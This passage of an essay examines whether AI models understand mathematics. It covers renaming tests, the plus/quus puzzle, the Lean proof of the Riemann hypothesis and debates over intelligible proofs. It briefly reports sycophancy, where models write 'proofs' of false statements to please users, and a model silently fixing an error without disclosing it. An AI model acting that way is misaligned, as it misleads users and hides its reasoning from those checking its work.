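| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 30.8% |

Li used the common 5% threshold and concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o depended on familiar names, while the three reasoning models kept the same accuracy. The second conclusion is too strong, because GPT-5's result of 8.6% means only that the test didn't clearly detect an effect. A larger test might detect one.

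All five models took significantly longer on the scrambled problems. This is only weak evidence against understanding, because a mathematician would slow down too. More surprisingly, partly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than random ones, perhaps because a half-recognisable name suggests the wrong idea.

Renaming also leaves the structure of arithmetic unchanged, so a model could recognise it. Li found no model that explicitly did so, but a stricter test would use axioms that don't describe any familiar system. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than these five. They have proved new theorems, which takes more than recognising names, but those theorems are still about concepts with a large literature.

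### Asked to prove something false

A student who understands the proof that √2 is irrational will object when asked to prove that √4 is irrational. The BrokenMath benchmark tests whether models object when asked to prove false statements. The usual failure is sycophancy, in which a model goes along with the user and produces a "proof". Petrov and colleagues list sycophancy among the persistent limitations of models that write proofs.

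More recent models can discover that a statement is false, as GPT-5.5 Pro did with the sum-product conjecture and the Claude agents did while formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. But the agents were looking for false statements, so we can't infer from their success how often a model objects when a user confidently asks it to prove one.

A system can also correct a mistake without reporting it, as GPT-6 Astra Ultra did with the wrong factorisation of x³ − x² − x + 1. Such a system could score well on a test of finished proofs and still be a poor teacher.

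### Does a model keep track of the argument?

Anyone who follows a proof has to remember which assumptions are still open, such as "Suppose n is odd" in a proof by contradiction.

Asperti and colleagues ask whether language models represent this information internally and update it as the proof goes on, or only reproduce the wording that usually accompanies it. They point out that asking a model to list its assumptions wouldn't settle the question, because the model could write a good list without having used one.

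Older networks called LSTMs had a "cell state", a set of numbers they updated after each word. The transformers behind current language models spread information across all the earlier tokens and look it up as needed. They have no dedicated place to store the current goal, although their internal activity may still encode it.

To test whether a model keeps a record of which assumptions are open, researchers could compare its internal activity just before and just after an assumption closes. If they found a pattern that seemed to record whether the assumption was open, they could change it and see whether the model started to misuse the assumption. Correct proofs alone can't show that the model keeps an internal record, since it can also reread what it has written.

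The agents in the Fermat project needed an external record, but that isn't evidence that they lacked understanding, because people also need notes for a proof of that size.

### Plus and quus

Tanswell and Berg argue that even if a future model had never made a mistake in mathematics, its record wouldn't give us what they call mathematical justification, the kind of support that a proof gives a theorem. Their argument adapts a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work.

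Kripke imagined an operation, *quus*, that gives the same answers as *plus* for all the sums anyone has done so far, but different answers beyond some enormous number. If a model has only been given sums below that number, its answers can't show which operation it has learned.

The same problem arises with any finite list of examples. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 fits the rule "the kth number is 2k", which gives 16 next. But it also fits

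2k + (k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4)(k − 5)(k − 6)(k − 7),

because the long product is 0 whenever k is between 1 and 7. When k is 8 the product is 5,040, so the next number is 5,056.

Tanswell and Berg apply this to every concept that a model learns from examples, including the rules of inference. A model might even add 2 and 2 correctly everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. They argue that testing can make us almost certain that a model is right without proving it, though they don't claim that such an error is likely.

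They compare such a model to the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. Each round of the test uses a randomly chosen trial number, and a number that isn't prime passes a round at most a quarter of the time, so it passes 20 rounds less than once in a trillion tries. The test is probably more reliable than many published proofs, but mathematicians don't call passing it a proof.

One explanation is that a proof should convince an expert who considers only its steps. Kenny Easwaran calls this property transferability. A list of trial numbers doesn't have it, because the reader has to trust that someone chose them at random instead of picking ones that the number being tested was known to pass.

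### Don't people have the same problem?

Human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples, so any of them might have learned quus instead of plus. If that possibility doesn't undermine human proofs, it isn't clear why it should undermine a model's.

Tanswell and Berg reply that we have good reason to expect people to generalise alike, because people share a biology and much of their culture. Long experience also shows that such misunderstandings are rare and easy to correct. Models, by contrast, have already made strange and unpredictable mistakes. So the argument casts doubt on models in particular, rather than on all knowledge.

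This reply works, but it weakens the claim that reliability can *never* be enough. We trust other people partly because we have long experience with them, and we could gain similar experience with models. If models went fifty years without misusing a concept, the only remaining reason to trust them less than people would be the difference in biology and culture, and it isn't obvious why that should matter so much.

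A reader who checks every step of a proof doesn't need to know who or what wrote it. Tanswell and Berg accept this in principle, but argue that for a long proof such checking is largely illusory. Many referees don't read every line of a human proof, but models make mistakes in unexpected places, so the referee has to stay alert throughout. This gets harder as mistakes become rarer, and a referee who has read 300 correct proofs in a row may stop looking for errors.

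Tanswell and Berg are also sceptical about having a model translate its English proof into Lean, since the translation could misuse a concept too. This is much less of a worry when the theorem has a short formal statement, because people can read the statement and Lean's kernel applies the definitions consistently throughout the proof.

We still have to trust a computer, a problem mathematicians have faced before. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen the whole proof. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem anyway, but many still wanted to know why it was true.

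### What mathematicians want from a proof

When an undergraduate asked on the forum MathOverflow what someone who wasn't Gauss or Euler could contribute to mathematics, the Fields medalist Bill Thurston replied, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis quotes this reply in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Thurston thought that even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered mainly because people developed new ideas in trying to prove it.

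For a long time the difference between proving a theorem and understanding it had little practical importance, because hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without understanding something new. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes proofs as a proxy for understanding and argues that they lose their value as a proxy once machines can produce them without anyone gaining understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians now get credit for solving open problems.

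A simple example shows what an explanation can add. The number 4,572 is divisible by 9, and so is the sum of its digits, 18. One way to prove that this is no coincidence is to write

4,572 = (4 × 999 + 5 × 99 + 7 × 9) + (4 + 5 + 7 + 2).

The first bracket is divisible by 9, so the whole number is divisible by 9 exactly when the digit sum is. This is a valid proof for 4,572.

A better explanation is that 10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9, so 100, 1,000 and every other power of 10 do too. A number therefore leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. With this explanation, the reader can invent a test for 11. Since 10 is one less than 11, its powers count alternately as +1 and −1, so we add and subtract the digits in turn, starting from the right. For 4,572 this gives 2 − 7 + 5 − 4 = −4, so 4,572 isn't divisible by 11.

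### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. If true, it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by less than about 550, and it gives a similar limit for every larger number.

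On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it in Lean, with a short announcement but no paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof fills 175,187 files and also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis. By the next day, Michael Rubinstein had compiled every file and checked the proof with Lean's kernel and a second, independent kernel, with no errors. The organisations behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

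A prose version exists, but Alpöge thought it unfit to publish. He first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages and called it a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted he had inflated the figure as a joke. The actual draft has about 60,000 pages, which would take more than 16 years to read at ten pages a day. Alpöge also said he expected most of it to be unnecessary.

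Other mathematicians began to write shorter accounts almost at once.

| Version | Date | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | 20 November | about 17 million lines | nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | thirteen hypotheses |
| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | short | one arithmetic bound |

Rubinstein's guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims that it doesn't prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on the Lean proof, a simplification of that proof, and Rubinstein's guide. Its derivation isn't a complete proof either, because it doesn't derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

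Readers of these accounts can learn how the main parts fit together, but they still have to rely on Lean for some of them. Models are helping to explain the proof as well as to produce it. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December.

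### A five-page counterexample

The next day, Anthropic released a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators on a Hilbert space, which we can think of here as rules that turn one infinite list of numbers into another. The question is whether every such rule maps some smaller part of the space into itself.

The shift is a simple example. It puts a 0 at the front of a list, so that (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) becomes (0, x₁, x₂, …). It turns every list that begins with 0 into a list that also begins with 0, so it never leads out of this part of the space, which mathematicians call an invariant subspace. They exclude the whole space and the part that contains only the zero list, because every operator maps each of them into itself.

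An operator on lists of complex numbers always has an invariant subspace if the lists have a fixed, finite length of at least two. Whether the same is true for infinite lists stayed an open question for decades. Claude's paper constructs an operator on infinite lists that has no invariant subspace.

The paper is only five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three different kernels accepted the Lean version and that its statement matches the original problem. One of those kernels checked 56,579 declarations for this proof and 1,484,729 for the Riemann proof, about 26 times as many.

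So a model-written proof of a famous problem doesn't have to be enormous. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the Riemann proof, because one suitable operator is enough to answer the question about invariant subspaces, and mathematicians can examine it directly. Anthropic's researchers also confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. And a short paper may not be enlightening, since an expert could check every step in five pages and still have no idea how anyone would think of the operator.

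### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something that mathematicians can share and understand. They reason that a proof lets us check a theorem ourselves, at least in principle, instead of taking an expert's word for it, and we can't do that if nobody can follow the proof.

On this view, we can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true before anyone has a proof of it in the full sense. This describes the situation in late November quite well, when mathematicians had stopped doubting the result but hardly any of them could explain it.

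The disagreement comes down to whether trusting Lean is more like trusting an expert or like following an argument. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat his checks, and we can't check an expert's opinion that way. But someone who runs the scripts learns only that the computer accepted the proof. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, though we could also say that what's missing is an explanation and still call the Lean file a proof.

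It's also unclear who has to understand a proof for it to meet their standard. Experts accept the 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups even though no one person can understand the whole argument. If it's enough for different people to understand different parts, the Riemann proof could also meet the standard once enough people have studied it. In that case, it may have been premature to call it an "empty triumph."

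### The missing definitions

Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, gives a more specific account of what machine-written proofs lack. He says that one of his best theorems was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was suspecting that something like it should be true and inventing definitions that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians later adopted the definitions and valued them more than the theorem.

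Models often prove results without developing concepts that people can reuse. Bessis quotes Daniel Litt's observation about the first round of First Proof that human authors often develop useful new objects and terminology as they write, while models "usually just plow ahead". He also describes a Lean proof by the company Math Inc of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The 200,000-line proof was correct, but it couldn't simply be added to Lean's library because it didn't offer definitions and lemmas that other people could use in their own work. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a part that people understand and a part he calls "Mathslop", which is correct but has never been understood by any human.

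Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that one way to measure a proof's comprehensibility is by how short it becomes when it can use a shared library and its own well-chosen definitions. A 50-line argument that occurs 20 times in a proof takes up 1,000 lines, but only 70 if it is stated once as a lemma and cited in one line each time. A good definition saves space in the same way when an idea recurs.

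Length alone can't determine how easy a proof is to understand, since removing every explanation also makes a proof shorter. But Letovsky's idea suggests that the original version of a proof might be a poor guide to how well people can eventually understand it. Quanta Magazine ran the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs" two weeks before the Riemann announcement.

In an essay written before that announcement, Bessis imagined an AI lab spending billions of dollars to produce a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he didn't expect exactly this to happen. The real proof is more than eight times as long, but it may offer more insight than he feared. Olga Holtz's derivation uses one of its central constructions, a long chain of theta lifts, which turn certain highly symmetric functions into others. It's too early to know whether number theorists will find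 other uses for that chain, but if they do, they will have gained a new idea from the proof as well as a theorem.

### Learning by formalising

Formal proofs can be intelligible too. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's library, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that writing formal mathematics by hand is a way of understanding it. Textbook definitions are often too general or not general enough, and long calculations can hide the main idea, so the person writing the Lean version has to find a better form first.

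Nuccio also thinks a carefully written formal proof can certify that someone has understood the argument, which is otherwise hard to demonstrate. This is a good reply to anyone who regards formalisation as mere checking, but it doesn't help much with the Riemann proof, because the understanding comes from doing the work by hand and a model did most of it. Nuccio says the activity has very little to do with AI.

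### Can proof quality be measured?

Petrov and colleagues built a benchmark called ProofRank to compare correct proofs with each other. It has 382 contest problems and uses five measures:

- **Conciseness.** A model shortens the proof as much as it can without changing the argument. If 350 words become 100, the original was 3.5 times as long as necessary.
- **Computational ease.** Another model judges which of two proofs relies less on heavy calculation or checking many cases.
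- **Cognitive simplicity.** The same model judges which proof is easier to follow.
- **Diversity.** The model being tested solves each problem four times, and the score depends on how evenly the correct solutions are spread over different techniques. Four solutions by one method score 0. Two by each of two methods score 1 bit, and four different methods score 2 bits.
- **Adaptivity.** This is the earlier test of whether a model can use a requested technique.

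DeepSeek V4 Pro's proofs were the most concise and used the least heavy calculation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were the most padded, averaging 3.5 times the necessary length. Most of the measures were only weakly related to how often a model was right, so a benchmark that counts correct proofs doesn't measure these differences.

Prompts could change how concise, computationally easy and cognitively simple a model's proofs were, though they often made the proofs moderately less correct. Some bad writing is therefore a default that a user can ask the model to change.

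Petrov and colleagues do not treat a high score as always good. A beginner may need detail that an expert would cut, and a long calculation can be safer than a clever shortcut. Adaptivity is the only measure where everyone should agree on which direction is better.

ProofRank's main limitation is that language models do nearly all the judging. They might find a proof easy to follow because it resembles their training data, and human readers might disagree. It also uses contest problems, whose solutions rarely need new definitions, so ProofRank can't measure what Bessis thinks is missing from research proofs.

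### Do readers learn anything?

There is little direct evidence on whether readers learn from models' proofs. Petrov and colleagues cite a study by Collins and colleagues in which people tended to rate a model's mathematics as more helpful when it was more correct, but helpfulness and correctness could differ substantially. Helpfulness ratings also don't measure learning, because a smooth explanation can make readers think they understand more than they do.

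A better experiment would give some readers a human proof and others a model's proof of the same theorem, then give both groups a new problem that the proof's main idea solves. For instance, after reading why the digit test for divisibility by 9 works, they could try to invent one for 11. A third group could read a version of the model's proof that the model had rewritten for beginners. If that group did as well as the readers of the human proof, the trouble would lie in how models write by default, and a better prompt might fix it.
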